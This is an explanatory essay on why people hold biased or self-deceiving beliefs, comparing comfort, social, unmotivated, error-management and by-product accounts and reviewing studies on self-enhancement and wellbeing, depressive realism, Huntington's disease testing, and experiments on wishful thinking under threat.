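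There are also doubts about whether self-deception is useful for deceiving others. McKay and Dennett mention the objection that someone who believes her own lie about where the food is can't go and eat it. In a preliminary study, McKay and colleagues had strangers meet briefly and then play a game in which each could cooperate with or cheat the others. Players could double the stakes with one partner, and they were less likely to choose people who scored high on self-deception. Evidence from attempts at persuasion supports Trivers better. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes an experiment in which people paid to present a man as good or bad convinced themselves before they convinced others.

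One of Simler and Hanson's examples fits their view rather badly. Researchers gave patients a cholesterol test and asked them months later what the result had been. The patients with the worst results were the most likely to misremember them, and remembered them as better than they were. Simler and Hanson explain this by saying that people benefit when others think they are healthy. But other people can't see a patient's cholesterol, and fear seems at least as likely a reason to forget a bad result.

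A biased belief may also have no motive behind it. A patient who has forgotten her test result will probably guess something ordinary. That guess will be too optimistic if the real result was terrible, and the worse the result was, the more optimistic it will look.

### Beliefs without any wish

On the unmotivated account, much apparent bias arises when people combine their prior expectations with what they see and hear, without being influenced by their wishes. In an example from Rigoli's *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026), someone who hears thunder in the dry season might conclude that it probably isn't raining. She could be wrong, but she isn't being irrational.

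Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how people can see the same evidence and still disagree. Rigoli gives the example of people who wonder, after a major hurricane, whether the climate is changing. Suppose they agree that there was a 70% chance of such a hurricane if the climate is changing and a 40% chance if it isn't. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the climate is changing should now be 94% sure, and someone who was only 10% sure should now be 16% sure. Both have treated the evidence correctly, though each will probably think the other is wilfully ignoring it.

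Differences in which sources people trust can make the disagreement worse. If you think a newspaper is usually wrong about such things, its report that the climate is changing gives you very little reason to believe the claim, and might even be a reason not to. Many children may likewise believe in heaven because they trust their parents.

This account can explain gloomy beliefs as easily as cheerful ones. The psychologist David Dunning, in a response to McKay and Dennett, observed that some errors last because people never get the feedback that would correct them. If you trust a stranger who then cheats you, you find out that you were too trusting, but if you refuse to deal with an honest stranger, you never find out that you were too suspicious. People should therefore end up underestimating how trustworthy others are, whether or not that belief makes them happy.

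Some evidence for self-flattery may not involve an error. If nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, so nine out of ten drivers are better than average. McKay and Dennett accept this point about driving, but reply that people also overrate themselves on traits that are spread evenly around the average.

The unmotivated account also gives good reason to re-examine studies that seem to show wishes affecting beliefs. In Kunda's caffeine study, only women who drank a lot of caffeine resisted the warning, and only when it described a serious danger. A woman who has drunk five cups of coffee a day for years and feels fine has fairly strong evidence against a serious danger but only weak evidence against a mild one, and a man's experience isn't evidence about the danger to women at all. All of Kunda's results could therefore have come from people who responded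 sensibly to the evidence they had and weren't afraid of the warning.

Rigoli's own model shows why the two explanations are so hard to separate. In it, people first unconsciously estimate how likely a claim is, as Bayes' theorem requires. They then choose what to believe by weighing what they expect to gain from the belief if it's true and if it's false. In one of his examples, a person puts the chance of climate change at 20%. Believing in it would be worth 10 to her if it's true and 2 if it's false, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If denying climate change has an expected value of only 2, she consciously believes in it, even though she unconsciously estimates that it's probably not happening.

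Asking her what she believes won't distinguish her from someone who has no stake in the matter and thinks that climate change is 80% likely. To tell them apart, one would have to change what the belief is worth to each of them without changing the evidence, and see whose opinion changes.

Cooper, Zanna and Taves's tranquilliser experiment is hard to explain without motivation. The pill presumably made people less uncomfortable without telling them anything new about the issue, and their attitudes stopped shifting. So some beliefs are probably motivated, though most apparently biased beliefs may not be. Rigoli finds the evidence for motivation compelling but thinks the debate is "far from settled". His model combines every kind of incentive into a single value, so it would fit equally well whether a person denied climate change because it frightened her or because she ran an oil company.

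### Cheaper mistakes

According to the error-management account, which Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle helped to develop, people can't avoid making mistakes, so their minds evolved to lean towards whichever mistake usually did less damage. McKay and Dennett borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich, in which an animal has to decide whether a food is poisonous. It misses a meal if it wrongly avoids good food, but it may die if it eats poison.

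Suppose eating a poisonous berry is 99 times as bad for an animal as going without a safe one, and let p be the chance that a berry is poisonous. The animal should refuse the berry when 99p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1%. If most berries are only slightly suspicious, it will be right to refuse many that are safe.

In the simplified model of hope and bad decisions, optimistic and pessimistic errors were equally harmful, and the pleasure of hope biased people towards optimism. Here pleasure plays no part, and one kind of error is more harmful than the other, so the bias can go either way. Researchers in this tradition have reported that people overestimate the danger from snakes, think approaching sounds will arrive sooner than they do, and see strangers from other ethnic groups as more hostile than they are. Men tend to overestimate how interested women are in sex, supposedly because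 missing a chance to have children was worse for their ancestors than being rejected. Women tend to underestimate how committed men are, supposedly because being abandoned was worse for their ancestors than a delay in having children.

This account also explains some of the optimism that Taylor and Brown described. If failing does little harm and succeeding brings a large benefit, people who overestimate their chances will do better than realists. These biases would make someone confident about asking for a promotion and terrified of a spider, which is roughly what Haselton and Nettle mean by "paranoid optimists."

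The account can also explain why a jealous man might be certain of an affair that never happened. If a partner's infidelity usually did more harm than needless suspicion, natural selection would have favoured people who were quick to suspect. Schipper and colleagues think that delusional jealousy is the extreme end of this tendency. McKay and Dennett doubt that the extreme cases were beneficial, but the account doesn't require that they were.

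Being careful doesn't require a false belief. We look before crossing a street even when we don't believe a car is coming, and an animal could refuse a berry that it correctly thinks is probably safe. McKay and Dennett therefore suspect that much of the evidence shows cautious habits without mistaken beliefs.

Joshua Ackerman and colleagues replied to McKay and Dennett that a false belief sometimes brings a benefit that a true one would not. A woman who underestimates a man's commitment may demand more proof of it, and so get more from him than a woman who judged him correctly. That seems possible, though a woman who judged him correctly could also demand more proof.

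### Drifting away from unpleasant thoughts

Some motivated reasoning looks far too trivial to serve any of these purposes. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who has been playing the computer game Civilization all evening and should get ready for bed at ten o'clock. The player reasons that this turn isn't a natural place to stop and that half an hour won't make much difference. No one else is there to persuade, and it would be strange to say that the player couldn't cope with knowing that it's bedtime.

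The post also points out that people often make excuses when an apology would obviously work better. If self-deception evolved to help us manage other people, we ought to be better at knowing when to apologise. The social account still seems right about some cases, such as someone who comes home two hours late and needs to persuade an annoyed partner that the delay was justified.

The post proposes that biased beliefs are a by-product of the two ways people make plans. On this account, an old process in the brain, which we share with other animals, looks for whatever will feel good soon, while a newer process considers the long term, including what other people will think. The old process tries out thoughts until it finds one that the newer process will accept, such as that this turn isn't a good place to stop. This happens because long-term planning evolved recently and natural selection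 hasn't had time to fix the problems, not because it benefits anyone.

In a comment on the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes gives a simpler version that doesn't depend on recent evolution. He thinks that humans and other mammals plan by searching for thoughts that seem good and dropping ones that seem bad. This is usually an excellent way to find a good plan, but when a possibility is unpleasant, the easiest way to get a better-feeling thought is to stop thinking about it. Byrnes doesn't think this tendency needs an evolutionary purpose, just as we don't need one to explain why humans can't fly, because it's hard to build a mind that plans without it. Anxiety partly counteracts the tendency by forcing our attention back to the problem.

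The unopened budgeting program that Astral Codex Ten describes may also be a case of this, since the person who avoids it may gain nothing and end up with a worse tax bill.

The by-product account is therefore closest to the comfort hypothesis. On both accounts, people drift towards beliefs partly because they are pleasant to hold. But on the comfort hypothesis, the belief protects a person from real harm that the truth would do her. On the by-product account, she could handle the truth, and would often be better off with it, but her attention turns away from it because it is briefly unpleasant.

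One commenter on the post asked about people who overestimate their chances of winning the lottery. They don't seem to get any reward soon, unless the hope itself is the reward. A by-product theorist can say that it is, but then the explanation is very similar to Brunnermeier and Parker's. The remaining difference is that in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, optimism makes people happier overall, whereas on the by-product account, nothing stops them from hoping even when it makes them miserable.

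### How the accounts differ on the six predictions

Many beliefs probably have more than one cause. A woman could learn about heaven from her parents, find the thought of it calming, and keep saying she believes in it partly because her friends do. The main dispute is over how much of the bias each account explains, so it's useful to know where their predictions differ.

The comfort hypothesis predicts that biased beliefs are pleasant. This is a good test against the error-management account, and against the social account in cases where a group admires a grim belief. To test it against the by-product account, we need to know what happens after someone loses a belief. If people are upset for a week and then as happy as before, they didn't need the belief. If they do badly for years, the comfort hypothesis looks much better, provided that they didn't also lose their friends.

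Bias in private doesn't necessarily count against the social account. On that account, people deceive themselves so that they can be sincere, and they still hold a sincere belief when they are alone. A man may therefore overrate his driving in private because he sometimes talks about driving. A fairer test is whether people are also biased about things they never expect to discuss with anyone.

The defenders of these accounts were not responding to this list of predictions, so much of the table below is inferred from what they said.

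| Prediction | Comfort hypothesis | Social account | Unmotivated account | Error-management account | By-product account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased beliefs are pleasant | Yes, compared with the truth | Only if the pleasant belief also wins approval | Only if the available evidence is flattering | Only if hope is the cheaper mistake | Yes |
| Bias grows as errors get cheaper | Yes | Yes, if other people still care about the belief | Somewhat, because experience corrects fewer errors | Depends on how unequal the two costs are | Yes, because nothing forces the person to face the error |
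| Bias grows under threat | Yes, mainly when people can't do anything about the threat | Yes, if it threatens their reputation or group | No, unless the threat brings new evidence | Yes, but often towards alarm | Unclear, because anxiety also holds people's attention |
| Bias works in private | Yes, at almost full strength | Little or none on matters that people never discuss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Losing the belief hurts | Yes, and the harm may last | Yes, if the person loses friends or status | Only if the belief was pleasant, and not for long | No, it's a relief to learn that an alarm was false | Yes, but briefly |
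| People avoid frightening information | Yes, especially accurate tests | Yes, if others might find out or expect them to act | No | No, if a warning would help them | Yes, even when it would help them |

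## Do inflated views of oneself make people happier?

The comfort hypothesis has more supporting data on self-image than on any other subject. If flattering self-views protect people from painful truths, people who overrate themselves should be happier than people who don't. On average, they report being a little happier, but psychologists disagree about whether overrating themselves contributes to this.

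### Who overrates themselves?

Most people say they are more intelligent, more charismatic and better at driving than the average person. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect, and Taylor and Brown counted it as evidence of positive illusions. Constantine Sedikides and colleagues found in 2014 that even prisoners considered themselves more prosocial than people outside prison.

The effect shows that a group is wrong on average, but not which of its members are wrong, since some people who think they are unusually intelligent are right. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* combines 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) of how well people's ratings of their own abilities match their test scores, grades and supervisors' evaluations. The correlations ranged from .09 to .63, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. So a high opinion of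 oneself is sometimes fairly good evidence of ability and sometimes almost no evidence.

Some people do seem to be plainly wrong about their own abilities. Tournament chess players can judge their strength from public ratings based on their results, yet Patrick Heck and colleagues (2024) found that players stayed overconfident after years of this feedback. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that even players who sorely lacked skill kept believing they were superior. This is hard to explain on the unmotivated account, which implies that errors should last mainly where nobody corrects them. However, an improving player may be right to think that her rating lags behind her skill. People also underrate themselves at some tasks, so overconfidence isn't universal.

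### The link with happiness

The main evidence that self-enhancement is good for people comes from Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, a meta-analysis of 299 samples and 126,916 people. They counted life satisfaction, good moods, few bad moods and few symptoms of depression as signs of wellbeing. People who self-enhanced more reported greater wellbeing, with a correlation of .18. This correlation is small, since differences in self-enhancement would account for only about 3% of the differences in wellbeing, but it was similar for men and women, for younger and older adults, and in American (.18) and East Asian (.23) samples.

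It also barely depended on how researchers measured self-enhancement:

| Measure of self-enhancement | Effect sizes | Correlation with self-reported wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating compared with an objective test | 18 | .20 |
| Self-rating compared with other people's ratings | 7 | .22 |
| Comparing oneself favourably with others | 51 | .22 |
| Questionnaires on narcissism or grandiosity | 54 | .13 |
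| Questionnaires on socially desirable answers | 122 | .19 |
| Other self-reports | 7 | .17 |

Only the measures in the top two rows compare what people say about themselves with an outside standard. Dufner and colleagues point out that the correlation is about the same with such a comparison (.20) as without one (.18), and conclude that real ability isn't producing the correlation.

Ten studies followed a total of 1,432 people over time. Those who self-enhanced more, or whose self-enhancement increased, had higher wellbeing later, even after the researchers controlled for initial happiness. The effect was .14. This is better evidence that self-enhancement causes happiness than a single survey could give. But Dufner and colleagues note that in other studies happier people went on to self-enhance more, and they think each may increase the other.

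If people need illusions to cope, the illusions should presumably help most when life is hard. Dufner and colleagues looked separately at people who were seriously ill or under great stress, including survivors of terrorist attacks and people caring for relatives with dementia. The correlation was .16, about the same as for everyone else, so these people didn't seem to benefit more from thinking well of themselves.

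The results are more mixed when other people do the rating. Friends, relatives and others rated self-enhancers' wellbeing slightly higher, with a correlation of .12. The correlation was .25 in six studies that used mental health experts. Three studies that used a different method of calculation found a correlation of −.17, which Dufner and colleagues attribute to the method.

They also looked at whether other people think well of self-enhancers. Strangers did, slightly (.11), but people who already knew them didn't (−.04). People who overrated their competence and assertiveness struck others as more competent and assertive (.21), but also less warm and trustworthy (−.10). This somewhat supports the social account, because von Hippel and Trivers would expect unjustified confidence to impress people, especially those who don't know it is unjustified.

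### Why inflation is hard to measure

Suppose a woman says that she is an excellent manager and very happy. She may in fact be one, and her happiness may come from a successful career rather than an inflated view of herself. To rule this out, researchers need a measure of her ability that doesn't depend on her own opinion.

She may also give high marks to everything. If she rates her management at 9 out of 10, her marriage at 9 and her life at 9, her answers will match whether or not any of these things affects the others. Psychologists call this problem shared method variance. A perfect test of management skill wouldn't solve it, because she would still be rating her own happiness.

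The other difficulty is arithmetical. The obvious measure of inflation is a difference score, a person's rating of her own ability minus her real ability. This score can correlate with happiness even when inflation has no effect on it. Imagine four people who take a test marked out of 10 and guess their own scores. Suppose happiness depends only on the guess, so that anyone who guesses 8 has a happiness of 7 and anyone who guesses 4 has a happiness of 5.

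| Person | Guess | Real score | Guess minus score | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | +4 | 7 |
| Cleo | 4 | 8 | −4 | 5 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Ben, who overrates himself, has a happiness score of 7. The two accurate people average 6, and Cleo, who underrates herself, has a 5. The correlation between the difference score and happiness is .71, and it appears because the guess is part of the difference score. A researcher who saw only the last two columns would probably conclude that illusions make people happy, but Ana has no illusions and is just as happy as Ben.

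The same arithmetic can make inflation look harmful. If happiness depended only on the real score, Ana and Cleo would be the happy ones, and the correlation would be −.71. Dufner and colleagues think something like this happened in the three studies that found a negative link. The researchers subtracted other people's ratings of a person from her own, and also relied on other people, including mental health experts, to judge how well she was doing. People who have a good impression of someone tend to rate her highly on everything, which gives her a low inflation score and a high wellbeing score.

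Dufner and colleagues recommend instead comparing each person's guess with the guess expected from someone with the same score. This avoids the false negative result, but it doesn't isolate inflation. In the example, people with high and low scores guess equally high on average, so the expected guess is 6 for everyone. Ana's guess therefore counts as inflated by 2 points even though it was exactly right, and the correlation between "inflation" and happiness is now perfect. This makes the agreement between the rows of their table less reassuring than it seems. Comparing self-ratings with an objective test shows that ability doesn't explain the link, but the link could still come entirely from having a high opinion of oneself, accurate or not.

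A better approach is to keep the guess and the score apart. If inflation itself makes people happy, then among people with the same guess, those with lower scores should be happier. Ben should be happier than Ana. Researchers can test this with polynomial regression, which predicts happiness from the guess (S), the real score (A), their squares and their product:

happiness = b₀ + b₁S + b₂A + b₃S² + b₄SA + b₅A²

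In the example, b₀ is 3, b₁ is 0.5 and the rest are zero. Response surface analysis plots the equation as a surface, with guesses on one horizontal axis, scores on the other and happiness as the height. If only a person's opinion of herself matters, the surface rises with her guess and stays level as her score changes. If accuracy is best, the surface has a ridge where guess and score are equal. If a slight exaggeration is best, as the psychologist Roy Baumeister proposed in 1989, the ridge lies where the guess is a little above the score.

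### Studies that separate the two

One of the best studies of this type is by Humberg, Dufner (who also led the meta-analysis) and colleagues (2019). *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?* compared six hypotheses using five studies and 2,823 people. The researchers tested people's reasoning ability and vocabulary, asked them how good they thought they were at each, and examined six signs of how well they were doing personally and socially. For most of these signs, the best predictor was simply how highly people thought of themselves. Inflated self-views mattered in a few specific cases, and there was generally little support for the idea that either accuracy or slight exaggeration is best.

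That last result is a problem for Baumeister's proposal. It also bears on the model of the woman and her exam, in which too little and too much optimism both left her worse off. Defenders of the model could reply that misjudging your own vocabulary does too little harm to show up in the results.

Joyce He and Stéphane Côté (2019) had journal reviewers approve their methods and analysis before they collected any data, and the journal agreed to publish whatever they found. According to The Varsity's *Self-insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019), 1,044 Americans took a 20-minute reasoning test and a test in which they identified emotions in 72 photographs of actors' faces. They then guessed their scores and, for a week, kept a diary of how satisfied they were with their lives, careers and relationships. He and Côté tested five hypotheses, including that accuracy is best,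 that a slight exaggeration is best and that only a high opinion of oneself matters, but the data did not meet the conditions for any of them.

They did find, as Côté told Scientific American for *New Insights into Self-Insight*, that the people who reported being best adjusted combined relatively low ability with a high opinion of it. If this pattern were reliable, it would support the defenders of positive illusions, since it would put Ben above Ana. He suggested that these people might be rating everything highly, which would explain why high self-ratings went with satisfaction but not why low test scores did. He and Côté treated the finding as preliminary because they hadn't predicted it.

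The earlier finding did not reappear in He and Côté's larger follow-up, *Are Empathic People Better Adjusted?* (2023), which studied 1,126 Canadian undergraduates and collected ratings of them from 2,205 people who knew them. Students who thought they were good at reading emotions were more satisfied with their lives, according to both their own ratings and those of people who knew them, but their actual skill made no difference. Actual skill did go with better relationships, whereas believing they had it did not. The life satisfaction results match those of Humberg and colleagues.

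In *How Self-Concept, Competence, and Their Fit or Misfit Predict Educational Achievement*, a preregistered study, Schneider, Lösch and colleagues (2022) followed 6,086 German pupils in 559 classes for up to four years, starting when they were about ten and a half. The pupils' opinions of their own maths and reading predicted their wellbeing better than their test results did, while their test results better predicted later achievement. How closely the two matched generally mattered less than either by itself. The wellbeing finding calls for some caution because the researchers counted self-esteem as part of wellbeing, and it isn't surprising that children who think they are good at maths also think well of themselves in general.

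Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses*, measured inflated self-views through behaviour rather than self-ratings. They invited 338 students in Canada and South Korea to bet on whether they would succeed at ten tasks, such as riddles and maths questions, and then try each one. A student who bet on herself won a dollar if she succeeded and lost one if she failed. If she didn't bet, a coin toss decided the result. Losing bets on oneself counted as positive illusions. Students with more of these illusions were no more satisfied with their lives in any of the three cultural groups. Korean students who bet on themselves more often were more satisfied (a correlation of .26), but Canadian students showed no such link. Each group had only about a hundred students, too few to detect a correlation of .18 reliably, so this is weaker evidence than the larger studies.

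### Can people judge their own happiness?

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who worked on the betting study and writes Replication Index, goes further and thinks there is currently no scientific evidence that positive illusions improve wellbeing. In nearly all the studies, people rated both themselves and their own happiness, and he argues that a habit of giving high ratings is enough to explain the results. He also objects that the questionnaires on socially desirable answers, which account for about half of the effect sizes in Dufner and colleagues' table, partly measure real differences in personality. For example, a man who says he rarely loses his temper may actually be calm.

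Schimmack is especially critical of a study by Taylor et al. (2003), whose abstract presents self-enhancers as well adjusted. Only 55 of its 92 participants named a friend who provided ratings, and he found no significant correlation between any of the study's measures of self-enhancement and the friends' ratings of mental health. Among the studies that used ratings by other people, he considers only one large enough to be useful. It had 900 participants, and the correlation was .17 or .08, depending on how the researchers calculated self-enhancement.

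Schimmack and Hyunji Kim then collected data from 458 students and both of their parents. They tested whether people's tendency to rate their own personalities favourably across all traits predicted the part of their wellbeing on which all three family members agreed. It didn't, although it predicted people's own ratings of their wellbeing much more strongly. Schimmack admits that illusions may still help in ways that close relatives can't see.

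Dufner and colleagues published before this critique, but their article suggests how they might answer it. They regard people as the best judges of their own wellbeing, and parents can fail to notice that their child is content. A fixed habit of rating oneself highly also can't explain why self-enhancers' wellbeing improved over time. They could add that the link between self-enhancement and wellbeing was strongest when mental health experts, who are presumably harder to fool than friends, rated wellbeing. But the studies with expert ratings were small. Two that Schimmack lists, which included survivors of the civil war in Bosnia and bereaved Americans, had 78 and 74 participants.

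He and Côté's follow-up is a better reply to Schimmack than any of these because it had over two thousand outside raters, who did see the link. It still doesn't show that illusions are healthy, because the raters saw a benefit of confidence, and students whose confidence was justified had the same benefit. The raters may also have been relying on what the students told them.

Research on physical health gives Schimmack some support. Zell, Stockus and colleagues (2022), in *Self-enhancement and physical health*, pooled 87 studies with 22,415 people and found a correlation of .01 between the two. Self-enhancers were slightly healthier by their own ratings (.09) but slightly less healthy on biological measures such as blood pressure and stress hormones (−.13). This suggests that some self-enhancers rate everything highly. Reed's finding that men with AIDS lived longer if they resisted accepting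 death also looks less typical in light of these results, although none of the conditions in the 87 studies was terminal.

Taylor and Brown also thought that illusions help people persevere, but tests of that claim can contain a similar error. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* reports a replication with 30 children aged six to eight. As in earlier studies, very overconfident children's performance held up better during a memory task. But a child who does badly in the first round by chance will look overconfident, and will probably do better in the next round because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat. The paper attributes the apparent benefit to this effect and to the way researchers had selected the children.

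### Are depressed people more realistic?

If people need illusions to be happy, people who see themselves accurately should be miserable. In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson seemed to find this pattern. They had students choose whether to press a button and then judge how much control they had over a green light. When the students had no control, the depressed ones tended to realise it, while the others thought they had some. Alloy and Abramson described the depressed students as "sadder but wiser", and the idea that depressed people judge themselves more accurately became known as depressive realism. Taylor and Brown relied on research like this, and other researchers have cited the 1979 study more than two thousand times.

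Later results were less clear. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012), a meta-analysis, found that depressed people were also too positive on average, but less so than other people, with a bias of 0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.29. The difference between the groups was larger in studies without an objective standard of accuracy, where one would least trust it. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* points out that the meta-analysis also found that both groups overestimated their control by about the same amount, 0.53 and 0.60 standard deviations.

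In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button experiment with 246 people recruited online and 134 students, after registering their plan. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, each person had 40 chances to press the button and then estimated how much control they had over the light. Two groups had no control, though the light came on a quarter of the time for one and three-quarters of the time for the other. A third group had some control. Among the students, depression made little difference to these estimates. Among the people recruited online, those with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, the reverse of what Alloy and Abramson found. Depression made no difference to how well people guessed their scores on an intelligence test.

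At least one recent result does support a link between inflated views of oneself and happiness. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* describes an app that played sounds its users couldn't affect. People without signs of depression thought they had some control over the sounds, whereas mildly depressed people rated their control as close to zero.

Even where the effect does appear, it may have a simpler explanation than depressed people having lost a comforting illusion. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* attributes it to depressed people pressing the button less often, so that they see fewer coincidences in which they press it and the light comes on. Someone who presses it constantly sees many, and may reasonably suspect that the button controls the light. This explanation doesn't require either group to be protecting itself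 from anything.

Depressive realism was the closest this literature came to evidence that people can't handle the truth about themselves. Dev and colleagues' results are good reason not to rely on it. Even a reliable link between depression and accuracy wouldn't have been strong evidence, because it wouldn't have shown that accuracy made the students depressed.

### What a benefit would explain

In the example of the four test-takers, Ana is as happy as Ben without any illusion, but Ben is happier than Dan, who has the same ability and knows it. If a high opinion of oneself makes people happy, Ben benefits from his illusion, because he can only have a high opinion of himself by being wrong, and learning his real score would make him less happy. The results of Humberg and colleagues therefore count against the idea that exaggeration has some special value, but not against the idea that a false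 belief can feel good.

Whether Ben would lose anything depends on whether his opinion of himself causes his happiness. If he thinks well of himself because he is happy, he could find out that he scored 4 and be disappointed only for an afternoon. Most of the studies can't settle this because they measured people's opinions without changing them. The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney made this point about He and Côté's first study, which didn't test what happens when people are given insight into their abilities.

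Even if an inflated opinion of oneself does cause happiness, people may not hold it for that reason. Schneider and colleagues discuss the big-fish-little-pond effect, a well-known pattern in schools. A child of middling ability thinks she is good at reading if her classmates are weak, and thinks less of herself if they are strong. She may well be happier in the weak class, but her opinion came from comparing herself with her classmates. If its purpose were to protect her, we would expect her to keep it after moving to a stronger class, when she would need it most, but the pattern suggests that her opinion of herself usually falls.

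## Do people believe what spares them fear?

Skill at driving or managing is hard to measure exactly, but a person's chance of having inherited a particular disease can be a definite number. Researchers can therefore check people's beliefs about frightening things against the facts more easily than they can check people's opinions of themselves. Research on frightening things contains the best evidence for the comfort hypothesis.

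### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease, which Bénabou and Tirole used as an example of people avoiding distressing information, usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. It causes involuntary movements, damages thinking and kills people about twenty years after it starts. It has no cure. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and since 1993 they have been able to find out for certain with a blood test.

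*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. Over the next ten years, only about 7% took the test, and about 5% took it before they had any symptoms.

The price of the test doesn't seem to have put many people off. Laboratories charged $200 to $300, and counselling could double that. Among people who hadn't taken the test, 20% said the cost was an important reason and 8% said the time it took was, but 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. People who had already noticed and acknowledged their symptoms were much more willing to take it. About 30% of them had taken it in this study and 75% in another. They could no longer hope they didn't have the disease, and proof of it could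 help them claim disability benefits.

At their regular visits, people estimated their chance of having the gene, and an investigator examined them for signs of the disease. People with few signs put their chance at about 40% on average. As the signs accumulated, the real chance rose towards 100%, but the average estimate rose much less. Even when the investigator was at least 99% sure that someone had the disease, the average estimate was only 52%, and 11% of these people said there was no chance that they had the gene.

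People who were unsure also mostly behaved like people who knew they were free of the disease, even when their symptoms implied a more than 90% chance of having it. Retirement was a partial exception at the highest risk. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given year as people who knew they didn't, and more likely to divorce or make a major financial change. If people who were unsure had planned for both possibilities, their behaviour should have fallen somewhere in between.

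More surprisingly, people at higher risk were more likely to take the test, although they had the most to fear from it. Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Suppose that a woman who hasn't taken the test believes she is healthy and plans accordingly. If the test shows that she has the gene, she loses the pleasure of expecting a healthy future (δ) but gains from planning properly (Ω). If p is her chance of having the gene, the test is worth p(Ω − δ) to her before she pays for it. Suppose Ω = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, on a scale where a healthy, well-planned life is worth 1. The test is then worth 0.05 if her risk is 50% and 0.09 if it is 90%, so even at 90% a small cost could put her off. If she values hope more than good planning (δ > Ω), she will never take the test.

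Some of the reported optimism may come from people not having noticed their own signs of disease, since the investigators didn't tell them what they had found. Oster and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how often people notice their symptoms, and still found a large gap between the risks people estimated and their real risks.

The disease itself may also have caused some of the optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, explain that it damages parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own disabilities. In studies they review, patients underestimated their own problems but judged other people's accurately. In another study, half of the people who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first, although they already knew they had the gene. Klinowski and Paulsen also note that people with the most visible symptoms were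 the most likely to say that they had no chance of having the gene. Under the model, the share of people who say this should never rise with their risk, but it might well rise if the disease were making them less aware of their symptoms.

People with few symptoms may be judging their risk accurately rather than optimistically. Someone who reaches middle age without symptoms is less likely to have the gene. By Oster and colleagues' own figures, the chance of having it is about 37% for people in their early forties with no symptoms and 24% for those in their late forties. The average age in the study was 42, so an estimate of 40% was about right.

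This makes the refusals more convincing evidence than the estimates. Klinowski and Paulsen accept that brain damage is an unlikely explanation for people without the gene, and most of those people didn't want the test either. Many people at risk evidently preferred hope to certainty, even though certainty would have helped them plan their lives.

### Electric shocks and lost money

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be at risk of Huntington's disease, so it's hard to show that fear made those at risk optimistic. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) created fear experimentally. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam chose an electric shock that they rated as painful. In each of 216 trials, they then saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and said whether it tilted left or right.

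In some rounds, a pattern tilted left meant a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a pattern tilted right did. The chance of a shock depended on the pattern's actual tilt, not on the participant's answer. Participants could win money for accuracy, which gave them a reason to report what they saw. They were right about 72% of the time when the pattern was safe and 69% when it was dangerous.

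The difference is small, but it is hard to explain without wishful thinking. Each tilt was dangerous equally often, so expecting one tilt more than the other couldn't have produced the result. People also had nobody to impress by seeing a safe pattern. If they had favoured the less harmful mistake, as a nervous animal does, we might expect them to have seen danger too often.

Engelmann and colleagues then ran similar experiments online, in which people could lose part of the money they started with. The table shows how much more accurate people were about safe patterns than dangerous ones.

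| Task | People | Threat | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern | 60 | Electric shock | 4 |
| One tilted pattern | 221 | Losing £5 or 10p | 17 |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | Losing £1 | 4 |
| More blue dots or more red dots? | 407 | Losing £1 | 8 |

Across all four experiments, people were right about 78% of the time for safe patterns and 70% for dangerous ones. In rounds without any threat, their accuracy was between these figures, which suggests that they were leaning towards the safe answer rather than panicking and answering at random. This bias doesn't seem to come from people believing, despite the instructions, that their answers affected their losses, because the 81% who correctly said that only the pattern mattered were about as biased as everyone else.

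People were more biased when the evidence was less clear. In the shock experiment, the bias was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the easier ones, and the other three experiments also found more bias on hard patterns. We would expect this from Kunda's work, since a barely tilted pattern leaves room for the answer a person wants. It also supports the simplified model's assumption that people can't easily reinterpret a clear result, which the model needed to explain why they avoid accurate tests.

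Larger prizes for accuracy didn't reduce the bias in the first three experiments, even though they were 20 to 200 times the smaller ones. People did seem to care about the money, because they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they couldn't do much better at judging a pattern that had already vanished.

The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Among those who sometimes counted, the larger prize reduced the bias. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. The money apparently helped only by getting people to look at better evidence.

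These results fit poorly with the second of the six predictions, that bias grows as the consequences of errors shrink. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people may deceive themselves automatically, as far as the evidence allows, without weighing the comfort of a belief against the consequences of being wrong.

The size of the threat also made little difference. People said they were more anxious about losing £5 than 10p, but the bias was only about 3 points larger for £5, which could easily be chance. This suggests that people lean away from unpleasant possibilities even when the threat is so small that almost nobody would need protection from it. That fits the by-product account better than the strong version of the comfort hypothesis. The experiments are still very good evidence for the weak version.

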